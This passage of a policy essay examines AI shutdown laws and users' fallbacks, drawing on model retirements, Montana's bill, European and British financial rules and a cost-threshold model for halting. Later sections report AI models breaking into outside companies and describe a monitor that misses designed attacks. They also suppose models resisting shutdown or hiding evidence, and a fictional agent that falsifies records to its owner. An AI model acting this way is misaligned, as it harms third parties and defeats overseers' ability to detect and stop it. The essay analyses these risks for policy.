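OpenAI gave way almost at once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 8 August that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and by 12 August it was back in the menu for all of them. Free users, who were the great majority, did not get it back. Altman admitted that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake", and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o.

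OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o was more careful. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Organisations with business, enterprise or education accounts could keep it until 3 April inside custom assistants they had already built. Since the first attempt, OpenAI had also let users of its newer models choose a friendlier tone and adjust how warm or enthusiastic the answers were, which was much of what the protesters had missed.

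Users protested again, with petitions and emotional farewells, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. But ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Most users were also on the free service and couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share among those who could must have been considerably higher.

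Fifteen days was hardly "plenty of notice" of GPT-4o's retirement, though anyone who remembered August had reason to expect it. That was probably enough time to copy old conversations and try another model. More time might have made little difference to someone who thought of GPT-4o as a companion.

There was also a safety argument for retiring GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter users too much, and later that year several families sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. OpenAI mainly cited low use and better replacements as its reasons for the retirement. If it had withdrawn GPT-4o in August as a danger to vulnerable people, some of those most at risk might have been among the people campaigning hardest to keep it.

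### Notice, substitutes and resistance

| | Claude at the Pentagon | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The customer's leaders | The developer | The developer |
| Notice | Six months, extended to seven | None for most users | 15 days, longer for some organisations |
| Substitute | OpenAI and xAI models, brought in during the phase-out | GPT-5, at once | Newer models with adjustable tone |
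| Outcome | Replaced by October, officials and Palantir say | Restored to subscribers within days | Retirement went ahead |

The Pentagon's seven months are a poor estimate of the minimum time needed to stop using a model. People often use whatever time a deadline gives them, and Maven, perhaps the most critical system, switched well before the deadline. A single company, Palantir, ran Maven and knew where it used Claude. Finding the smaller uses scattered among hundreds of contractors may have taken longer than replacing them. In an emergency, officials could have ordered Palantir to switch much faster, but they would have had to accept more mistakes from people working with an unfamiliar model during a war.

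Advance notice and substitutes seem to have helped the Pentagon, since nobody has publicly reported an operation that failed because Claude was withdrawn, though such a failure would probably be classified. By contrast, CEPA complained that the June order on Fable 5 allowed no transition period, though Fable 5's users could fall back on Opus 4.8.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o shows why a substitute shouldn't be judged only by its ability. GPT-5 was available immediately at no extra cost to subscribers, but it didn't do what some of them wanted. The same could happen in more serious work. A hospital might replace its model with one that scores higher on medical tests but writes longer summaries, which nurses on a busy ward then stop reading.

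The reason the February retirement succeeded when the August one had failed is less clear. OpenAI gave notice, improved the substitute, waited until fewer people were using the old model, and was more determined. Any of these might have been enough, and the company has published nothing that would separate their effects.

Soldiers and contractors could not campaign for Claude as ChatGPT's subscribers did for GPT-4o, but the government gave them time because it needed their work to continue. Anthropic could go to court, but it didn't win in time to keep its place as a supplier. OpenAI's subscribers had no legal right to GPT-4o, but they could cancel their subscriptions and embarrass the company in public. Free users could only embarrass the company, and they did not get the model back.

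It was also easy for OpenAI to give in. It still had GPT-4o's weights and was already running the model for software developers, so restoring it meant changing a menu and finding some computing power. A company obeying a shutdown order could not restore a model at its customers' request, no matter how many asked. Customers would have to persuade the official who signed the order, and a hospital that had lost its scheduling system would have a stronger case than a subscriber who missed talking to a friendly chatbot.

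## Rules that make users keep a fallback

The Pentagon initially gave itself six months to replace Claude with other models, but a hospital might have only an hour if its supplier receives a shutdown order. Legislators can help by requiring organisations to prepare a fallback and practise using it. This would also help in an ordinary outage, so it is worth doing even if no government ever orders a shutdown.

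The federal AI Kill Switch Act would not require users to keep a fallback, and would have the Secretary only consider backups on the developer's side. Montana's legislature considered a much stronger rule in 2025 for AI that controls critical infrastructure. The most detailed rules now in force apply to financial firms in Europe.

### What Montana took out

Montana's Right to Compute Act mainly limits the government. The state may restrict people's lawful use of their own computers only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The bill that its sponsor, State Senator Daniel Zolnikov, introduced also placed a safety duty on any organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure. The table compares that bill, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), with the enacted text, Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act*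 (2025).

| | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI counts | Any AI that wholly or partly controls a critical facility | Only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |
| Turning it off | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Harm from a shutdown | The operator must consider disruption "as appropriate" | No requirement |
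| Fallback | The operator must have one, with a plan for running the facility without the AI, and must test the plan | No requirement |
| Paperwork | A risk-management policy, reviewed every year | A reasonable risk-management policy, written after the AI is in use |

The bill therefore lost its requirement to be able to disable the AI. Zolnikov requested the change himself, according to a Senate committee amendment published by the Montana Legislature. In March, when the bill had already reached the House, Yellowstone Public Radio (2025) still reported that it would provide for returning a critical AI system to human control in an emergency. Senators had probably already removed that safeguard. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that only the policy requirement remained.

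Suppose a water company lets an AI agent adjust the chemicals in its treatment plant. The bill as introduced would have required the company to give its staff a way to take the agent off the controls, and to test its plan for running the plant without it. The enacted law lets the company connect the agent first and write a policy later. When writing the policy, the company has to consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework recommends a means of deactivating AI systems that misbehave, so a careful company would still build one. But a company that considered and rejected the advice could argue that it had complied. The act sets no penalty and assigns no agency to check the policy.

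The water company might not need a policy. The Montana act doesn't define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the phrase for decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan or medical care, and that meaning wouldn't cover the dose of chlorine in a tank. The Montana act also excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language, provided its terms of use prohibit unlawful content. That describes most chatbots built on frontier models. A court might decide that an agent operating pumps does more than generate content, but the company could reasonably argue otherwise.

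Montana's original wording on disruption was almost the same as the sentence in California's SB 1047, but it would have worked better because it applied to the model's users rather than its developer. A waterworks knows which of its operations would stop if a model were shut down, while a developer in San Francisco might not know that the waterworks depends on its model.

The amendment also removed some legal support for future rules. The introduced bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical facilities as an example of a compelling interest, and the enacted text replaced that example with the risk-management policy. The list only gives examples, so a county could still try to require manual controls at its waterworks, but it would have to persuade a court that the controls served a compelling interest.

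### Exit plans for European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires each firm to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, such as making payments. The firm must identify an alternative, plan how to move its work and data there or bring them in-house, and test the plan. The move must not interrupt its business or lower the quality of its service to customers.

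The contract must also give the firm an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running. This works well when a bank leaves over price or poor quality, but it would be useless after a shutdown order, because the developer couldn't lawfully keep running the model. A bank that relies on a frontier model therefore also needs a plan for losing it without any transition, which is much harder to write.

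DORA's other tests could help with this. At least once a year, firms must test the systems that support their critical functions and their plans for keeping those functions running. The most important firms must also let testers simulate attacks on their live systems, normally every three years. But none of these tests has to include the sudden loss of an AI model. A bank could base its annual test on a flooded data centre and not learn what its fraud team would do without Claude.

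A hosted model is a technology service under DORA, so a bank that uses one for a critical function must have a plan for leaving it. DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee the model's developer if they designate it as critical to the whole financial system. To decide which suppliers to designate, the authorities started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A supplier has six weeks to object before its designation becomes final, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

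The first list, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and makers of financial technology. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. If a Frankfurt bank uses Claude through Amazon, the authorities therefore oversee Amazon but not Anthropic, whose engineers would carry out a shutdown.

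Vixio's *ESAs’ List Of Critical ICT Providers Marks A Key Milestone* reports that the authorities chose suppliers for the list whose services were both systemically important and hard to replace. A year later, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers increases operational risk. Both judgments concern concentration, and neither measures how many days a bank would need to replace a model, which an official considering a shutdown would most want to know.

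### Britain's critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. It now covers cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. The Treasury's first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported five more on 17 November. These were BlackRock, Bloomberg, and three providers of payment and other financial technology, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

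Google and Microsoft also sell access to frontier models, and Google develops its own. But according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends. Designating Google's cloud business does not automatically bring Gemini under supervision.

In January the Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In April it criticised the Treasury for failing to commit to that date, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported. The Treasury has since designated the major cloud providers, and it can still add AI developers because the law doesn't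 limit the number of designations.

Designation would give banks some useful information. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during a major incident. They must also assess their own compliance every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. If Anthropic had these duties, it might tell a British bank about a shutdown before the bank's software started returning errors.

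The regime is meant to keep services running, but even a supplier with excellent engineers and several data centres would have to stop if it received a shutdown order. Banks therefore still need their own fallback, and British rules leave the planning to them. From 2027 they will have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers, which should help officials see how many banks would lose the same model.

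### How much finance depends on AI

Finance has better figures on its dependence on AI than most critical services do. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, surveyed 196 companies for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (October 2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the companies use AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the 2024 and 2026 surveys had different respondents.

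The sample probably has a higher share of heavy users than the sector as a whole. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 government survey in which only 21% of finance and property firms had adopted AI. Even in the October survey, ten firms accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported, while almost half of the firms had ten or fewer.

UK financial firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, meaning that a failure could have serious consequences. Suppliers provided 53% of those systems, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). While 77% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI they built, only 24% said so of the AI they bought. Most relied on contracts and suppliers' assurances instead.

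These percentages do not show how many systems run on frontier models. A bought-in system might be a small fraud detector unrelated to Claude or ChatGPT. Generative AI, which includes frontier models, made up 56% of all reported systems, but that figure also covers many smaller models. To give a better answer, a bank would need to know which model each product uses, and most banks do not know their bought-in systems that well.

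Firms use AI more for support than for final decisions. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about agents, 80% used them, mostly to advise staff, help with office work or write code. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents for sensitive work such as making payments or trades, or expected to within a year.

Losing every model tomorrow would therefore slow down many British financial firms but might not stop payments. That could change quickly, since 40% of respondents rated their critical dependence on suppliers as a high or severe concern now and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

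Euro-area banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and managing investments, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The article summarises Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which found that firms sharing a provider could face the same risk even if they used AI for different tasks. If a model becomes unavailable, one bank might be unable to assess loans while another struggles to check payments.

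### How a fallback fails

The simplest mistake is to choose a fallback that runs on the same model. A bank might use Claude through Amazon and name Claude through Google's cloud as its fallback. This protects the bank if Amazon has an outage, but it would not have helped a user of Fable 5 in June, when access through resellers ended too. The duplication is harder to spot when the second supplier sells a finished product and doesn't mention whose model it runs on.

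An older model from the same developer is a better fallback, but a shutdown order could cover it too. A rival's model is safer still, though two different models can fail together if they share a weakness. Members of an advisory group of financial firms, technology companies and academics raised this possibility in February, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

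A rival model may also be difficult to use at short notice. Engineers have to connect it to the bank's records, rewrite instructions that suited the old model and check its answers. techUK (2026), the technology industry's trade body, said that "substitution in theory does not mean substitution in practice", because firms build their systems closely around particular suppliers. A contract with a second developer helps, but engineers still need weeks to prepare the new model unless they do this work beforehand.

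Manual work may also fail as a fallback, because too few staff can do it. An analyst who joined a bank last year may never have investigated a suspicious payment without a model's summary. Experienced colleagues may remember how, but there may be far fewer of them if the bank cut staff when it adopted the model. Written instructions would help the analyst a little, but regular practice would help much more, and would show managers how many payments the team can check in a day without the model.

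Even a good fallback can fail when everyone uses it at once. Suppose one developer handles 40% of all requests to frontier models, and three rivals handle 20% each. If the first developer's models are shut down and each rival has enough spare machines to handle 15% more requests than usual, together they can absorb 9 of the 40 percentage points, or less than a quarter of the displaced work. A bank would not discover this shortage by testing its fallback when demand is low.

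The real shortage might be less severe, because a cloud company could reassign the halted model's machines to other models, though this takes time and not every model runs on every kind of processor. The advisory group also discussed how the concentration of computing capacity and expertise could limit firms' response to a disruption. A hospital or bank can protect itself by paying to reserve capacity, but others then can't use that capacity.

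Financial authorities have started to take this kind of simultaneous failure seriously. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade association, noted in a summary of the Bank of England's July stability report that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. In August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the international Financial Stability Board, urged firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption across "multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Both warnings were mainly about cyberattacks, but a bank would need much the same fallback after a shutdown order.

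Some members of the advisory group worried that a kill switch for an AI system could also unintentionally stop a bank's payments. This could happen if payment software waits for a model's approval that never comes. Engineers can set the software to continue after a few seconds without an answer, but it would then let through unchecked payments. They have to choose between these risks before the model stops.

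### Two banks, one shutdown

Suppose two banks of the same size use the same frontier model to examine suspicious payments. Each bank's ordinary software flags 20,000 payments a day. The model clears 19,000 and passes the other 1,000 to the bank's 50 analysts, who can each check 20 a day. At midnight the developer receives an order and stops the model.

The first bank's exit plan names a second supplier, but the bank has never tested the plan. The second supplier turns out to use the same model. The bank's analysts can still check 1,000 payments, which leaves 19,000 unchecked at the end of the day. Managers must either hold those payments, so that some customers can't pay their rent, or release them and accept the fraud.

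The second bank sends a few payments to a rival developer's model every day to check that the connection works. It has reserved enough capacity there for 12,000 payments. It has also kept its older fraud software and trained 60 people from other departments to help the analysts. The rival model is a little less reliable, so it clears only 90% of the payments it receives.

| In one day | First bank | Second bank |
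|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Cleared by the rival model | 0 | 10,800 |
| Released by the older software as low risk | 0 | 7,000 |
| Checked by staff | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Left waiting | 19,000 | 0 |

The second bank will still miss some fraud among the 7,000 payments that the older software releases, and it has 60 people away from their normal jobs. It could probably manage like this for a week or two, but not for six months. It has also paid every year for capacity, software and training that it hardly used.

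In the bank's first drill, a year earlier, the rival model worked, but only nine of the 60 helpers could log in to the payment system because nobody had given the others permission. The bank fixed this in an afternoon. During a real shutdown, the same fault would have left more than 1,000 payments waiting while the helpers telephoned the IT desk.

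## How dependence changes the decision to shut a model down

The second bank's preparations make a shutdown easier for its customers to bear, and so easier for an official to order. The official has to weigh the serious harm the model might do if it keeps running against the disruption that halting it will almost certainly cause the people who use it. Much of the argument over shutdown laws is about how both losses change as more work comes to depend on the models.

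### A threshold for halting

Under a simple rule, halting a model is worthwhile when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss a halt would avert, is greater than the loss the halt would cause. The probability of harm must therefore exceed the ratio of the loss caused to the loss averted.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose officials suspect that criminals are using a model to attack power companies, and that halting it for a month would prevent $50 billion in losses. When the model is new, the halt would cost its users $1 billion. Two years later, hospitals, banks and factories rely on it, and the same halt would cost $15 billion. If those users had kept working fallbacks, the halt would cost $3 billion.

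| Situation | Cost of halting | A halt pays above | If it averts only half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people depend on the model | $1 billion | 2% | 4% |
| Many depend on it, without fallbacks | $15 billion | 30% | 60% |
| Many depend on it, with fallbacks | $3 billion | 6% | 12% |

If the officials put the probability of an attack at 10%, they would halt the model when it is new. Two years later, once people depend on it, they would leave it running at the same probability unless fallbacks were in place. The law and the switch are the same in all three cases, so the officials' formal leverage doesn't change, but they can use less of it when people depend on the model and have no fallback.

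The rule assumes that a halt works fully, but it may work only in part, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Switching off a model stops one component of a process, and other people and programs may already have acted on its output. The last column of the table shows the effect when a halt can prevent only half the damage. If a halt could prevent less than $15 billion in damage, it would not be justified for users without fallbacks, however likely the damage was.

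The rule also assumes that officials know the cost. Suppose the $15 billion is the average of two equally likely figures, $5 billion and $25 billion. An official who goes by the average still shuts the model down once the risk exceeds 30%. One who expects to be blamed for the worst outcome will treat the cost as $25 billion and wait until the risk exceeds 50%.

Real estimates are at least as uncertain. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimated the cost of a fictional scenario in which AI systems destabilise the electricity supply, governments remove AI from critical infrastructure, and public services then get worse. It assumed that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months, and averaged the two results to get $2.26 trillion. If losses rise in proportion to the shortage, the range is about $1.1 trillion to $3.4 trillion.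 The estimate is based on the missing electricity and doesn't include a separate figure for the cost of withdrawing the AI, which an official would need.

Dependence can raise the loss a shutdown would avert as well as the cost of the shutdown. A model with a medical fault can injure more patients if a thousand hospitals use it than if ten do. If wider use doubled the averted loss from $50 billion to $100 billion while the cost rose to $15 billion, the threshold would be 15%, instead of the 30% it would be if only the cost had risen. But a criminal using a model to design a pathogen doesn't become more dangerous when hospitals use the same model to plan shifts. Dependence therefore discourages a shutdown most when a few people are misusing a model that works well for everyone else.

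### Does dependence have to grow?

The worry that people might become unable to switch AI off predates the shutdown bills. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that AI could become as central to daily life as the internet, and that shutting it down might then be disruptive or even impossible. It also predicted that some users would resist a shutdown, as users of Bitcoin and illegal websites have.

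In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues later tried to explain how this would happen, starting with competition. A company that keeps people checking every decision is slower and more expensive than a rival that hands those decisions to AI, so it has to do the same or lose business. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. A hospital might stop training people to plan shifts a year before it buys the software, so its manual fallback would already be weaker when the software arrived.

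*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same process on a smaller scale, in which each decision to rely on AI makes it slightly harder to act without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the end point, where essential infrastructure and markets can't be separated from AI without risking collapse. It compares AI with the power grid, which a government could shut off only by causing immense damage. In terms of the simple rule, the damage from halting a model keeps growing until no realistic probability of harm from the model is high enough to justify halting it.

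People might notice their growing dependence and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios make people far too passive, because they include the pressures that speed up dependence but leave out those that would slow it. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

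These examples show that resistance is likely, but they're weaker evidence that it works. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also expects AI companies, their staff and the firms whose income depends on them to form a powerful opposing bloc. An official considering a shutdown might then face organised pressure from both sides. That is more hopeful than a society that no longer objects, but it wouldn't speed up the decision.

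Both sides argue mostly from theory and history, and neither has measured how quickly a halt is becoming more disruptive. The little direct evidence suggests that a halt would still be only fairly mildly disruptive in some important places. For example, few British financial firms let agents act with broad autonomy, and the Pentagon managed to replace Claude.

The Pentagon case also points to a difference between depending on one model and depending on AI in general, which is missing from much of this literature. An organisation whose staff can no longer do the work without AI may still be able to change suppliers in a week. A shutdown order normally covers one developer's models, so switching to a rival's model can limit the disruption even if the predictions about lost human skills are right, unless all the leading models share the same danger.

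### What a mandate can preserve

The best argument for a shutdown mandate is that halting a model may not stay easy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems as fairly simple while they are confined to data centres. Once a system has spread beyond them, it may be impossible to find all the machines it runs on, and it's unclear whether anyone could shut it down.

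The remaining options would be drastic. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that a government might in principle use alone and at short notice:

- an electromagnetic pulse set off high in the atmosphere, which would disable electronics over a wide area;
- a shutdown of the global internet;
- specialised AI tools sent to fight the rogue system.

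According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer concluded that completely shutting down the world's networks would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher suggests reserving the most extreme measures, such as cutting off power and production, for a threat to human control of the world, because the resulting loss of medicine, food and water would probably affect billions of people.

Even the $15 billion halt in the example is cheap compared with that. A mandate therefore helps protect against having to choose between a disaster and a remedy that is nearly as bad. It is worth having even if officials seldom order a shutdown, as long as they would order one in the worst cases.

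A mandate could also save time. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* points out that someone who discovers a serious problem in another company's model might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A regulator might have to reach several companies at once. A tested communication channel and a named person on duty at each developer would remove much of that delay and cost very little.

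Supporters also expect a mandate to make other people prepare for a shutdown. There are already signs of this, although Congress hasn't passed the AI Kill Switch Act. The research firm Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* told companies to design their systems so that work can continue if a supplier is forced offline. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advised organisations to have a plan. But Gartner sells this kind of advice, and advice doesn't ensure that organisations have a working fallback.

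Testing gives better evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* reports that several heads of security tested a kill switch and found that some AI services did not stop immediately. Their staff had to isolate those services in several steps before they could be confident the services had stopped. This is an anecdote about an unstated number of companies, but California's proposed demonstrations are meant to find the same kind of fault.

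Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that a mandate gives officials much power they can use. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access to a system but find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. A better shutdown mechanism doesn't change how much harm the disruption would do. The developer has a shutdown mechanism in all three rows of the table, and the threshold falls from 30% to 6% only because of users' preparations.

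A shutdown mandate might even increase dependence on AI. If hospitals believe that the government can halt a dangerous model, they may feel safer adopting AI, and a shutdown would then do more harm. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. Legislators could guard against it by also requiring critical users to prepare for a shutdown.

Preparations that keep a service running can also hinder a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra copies of a dangerous process make it harder to interrupt. If a hospital keeps a second copy of a model in another data centre in case the first one floods, the people carrying out a shutdown have one more copy to find.

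### Waiting for better evidence

Officials will rarely have a reliable probability to put into the rule. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, their measures may not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Dependence makes waiting more attractive. Suppose, in the invented example, that investigators need two days to find out whether the danger is real. If it is, the attack does $20 billion of damage in that time, and a halt on the third day can still prevent the other $30 billion. Halting at once costs $15 billion whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real and $35 billion if it is, which is the $20 billion of early damage plus $15 billion for the later halt.

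At a probability of 20%, officials without fallbacks should wait, because waiting costs an average of $7 billion, which is less than the cost of halting at once. With fallbacks, they should halt at once, because that costs $3 billion and waiting costs an average of $4.6 billion. Halting at once becomes the better choice when the probability exceeds about 43% without fallbacks, or about 13% with them.

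The result is much worse if the damage comes faster. If the attack does $40 billion of damage in the first two days, only $10 billion remains to be saved when the investigators report on the third, which is less than the $15 billion cost of the halt. Officials who start with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous would not be sure enough to halt it on the first day. By the third day they would be certain, but under the simple rule they would still leave it running because a halt would cost more than it saved, so they would never use their power. This is the strongest case against relying on formal leverage, since it can happen even when officials are brave and sensible.

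How often this would happen depends mainly on how quickly people notice that something is wrong. Recent incidents suggest that they can be slow to notice. An opinion article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu in August says that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies.

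Automated monitoring should shorten these delays, but it misses a lot. Axios reported on Anthropic's tests of the monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, one of its earlier 2026 models. The company ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Testers had designed the attacks specially, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch, but an intelligent attacker would do the same. A model might also lengthen the delay by interfering with its own shutdown or hiding the evidence for one.

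Even after people notice an attack, they may not know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes four exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and about a week later in the game they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they wanted to identify the attacker before choosing.

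The participants also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, as well as backups for critical infrastructure. They said the United States had not done the necessary work. The exercise can't show how long it would really take to identify an attacker, because its designers decided when that would happen. But it is useful evidence of what experienced people ask for under pressure. They asked for better information and for ways to carry on during the crisis, which would address both sides of the simple rule.

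Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown when it's needed if they know it will do only manageable harm. He suggests starting with food, medicines and spare electricity supplies. His claim is plausible and follows from the simple rule, but nobody seems to have tested it on real officials.

### Stopping less than the whole model

Some people think officials and companies usually don't have to choose between a disruptive shutdown and a dangerous delay, because they can stop something smaller than the whole model. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that cuts off the resources an agent needs. If one customer's agent is misbehaving and is cut off, that customer loses an afternoon's work, but hospitals keep their access to the model.

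A short pause can help in much the same way. If the first two days of a halt in the two-day investigation example cost $5 billion of the full $15 billion, officials could halt the model at once and restore it on the third day if the suspicion proved wrong. Halting would then be worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is right were above 20%, compared with 43% if officials had to commit to the whole month. The saving would be smaller if most of the disruption came in the first hours, before users had switched to other ways of working.

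Some measures can take effect before anyone has made a decision. Gruetzemacher compares them to the rules that stop share trading when prices fall too fast and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when a reading leaves the safe range. They are designed to trip automatically and to be easy to reset, and he thinks companies could introduce them for AI now without much political resistance. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff have half an hour to check whether an alert is real, and that the company is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

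A good partial measure, though, makes officials much more likely to act but much less likely to order a full halt. Suppose that disabling a model's hacking abilities would avert $30 billion of the $50 billion loss and cost only $1.5 billion. That is worth doing if the chance of the loss is above 5%, so officials should do it early. A full halt would then avert only another $20 billion and cost another $13.5 billion. It would be worth ordering only if the chance of the loss were above 67.5%, compared with 30% without the partial measure.

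That is the right result if the partial measure works as well as they think. If it doesn't, they may lose valuable time finding out. Engineers can contain an accidental fault by disabling the function that caused it, but an attacker will try another route. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials facing an adversary to keep each measure in place until they have removed the threat, since relaxing it too soon would undo their progress.

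Colgan and colleagues give an example of how the smaller measures might fail. A firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates passwords that nobody has a complete list of, so revoking the known ones isn't enough. The developer has no control over the modified copy. The agent also sends its owner false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

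The example is fictional and combines several kinds of bad luck, although Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system would try to bring about such a combination. It is a good reason to keep the stronger measures ready, but it is weak evidence of how often anyone would need them. Most incidents will probably be simpler.

### Mistakes and political abuse

Making justified shutdowns easier also makes unjustified ones easier. If a halt costs only $1 billion, it is worthwhile once the probability of the loss it would prevent is just above 2%. Officials who halted models at that probability would be wrong about 49 times for every time they were right. The total cost would still be no more than the loss they averted, but customers would have gone through 50 interruptions, only one of which prevented a loss. They might well stop believing the warnings or stop using the models.

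Automatic measures have the same difficulty, because a more sensitive alarm goes off more often for no reason. A false alarm that suspends one agent is a nuisance. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, where one false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. The half-hour that OpenAI's staff have to check an alert is a compromise, since it lets them catch some false alarms but also gives an agent time to do a good deal of damage.

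Besides making honest mistakes, an official may order a shutdown to punish a company or please voters, without weighing probabilities. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises Rozenshtein's essay, treats the June order against Anthropic as the kind of abuse that Amodei had warned about.

Public opinion could add to the pressure to shut a model down. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Politicians facing an election might find a dramatic shutdown popular, at least until it disrupted their voters' lives.

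Dependence gives some protection against abuse of the shutdown power. A president who shuts down a model that hospitals need will soon face complaints from them. Fallbacks weaken that protection because they make any shutdown, including a spiteful one, easier to get away with. But they also reduce the harm to the people affected, and it would be perverse to leave patients exposed in order to restrain a politician. Court review, published evidence and an expiry date are better restraints, and they work however much or little harm the shutdown does. But they take time, which is a serious drawback in the fast-moving attack described above.

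The Washington Examiner writers who oppose a mandated switch still want more resilience, as do Gruetzemacher and the participants in RAND's exercises. People in this debate disagree less about fallbacks than about almost anything else. The remaining disputes depend on a few factual questions, and better evidence could settle some of them.

| Disagreement | Evidence so far | Evidence that would help |
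|---|---|---|
| Will users prepare if the law binds only developers? | Consultants are advising them to | Results of unannounced drills at hospitals, banks and utilities |
| Will a clear warning come before most of the damage? | Developers found some break-ins days or months late | Times of first sign, discovery and harm in every reported incident |
| Will smaller measures be enough? | Products exist, but Anthropic's monitor missed half of a set of designed attacks | Tests in which skilled attackers try to get round each measure |
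| Can officials be trusted with an easy switch? | One disputed order, with no public technical standard | Published reasons for each order, and a later review of whether it was right |

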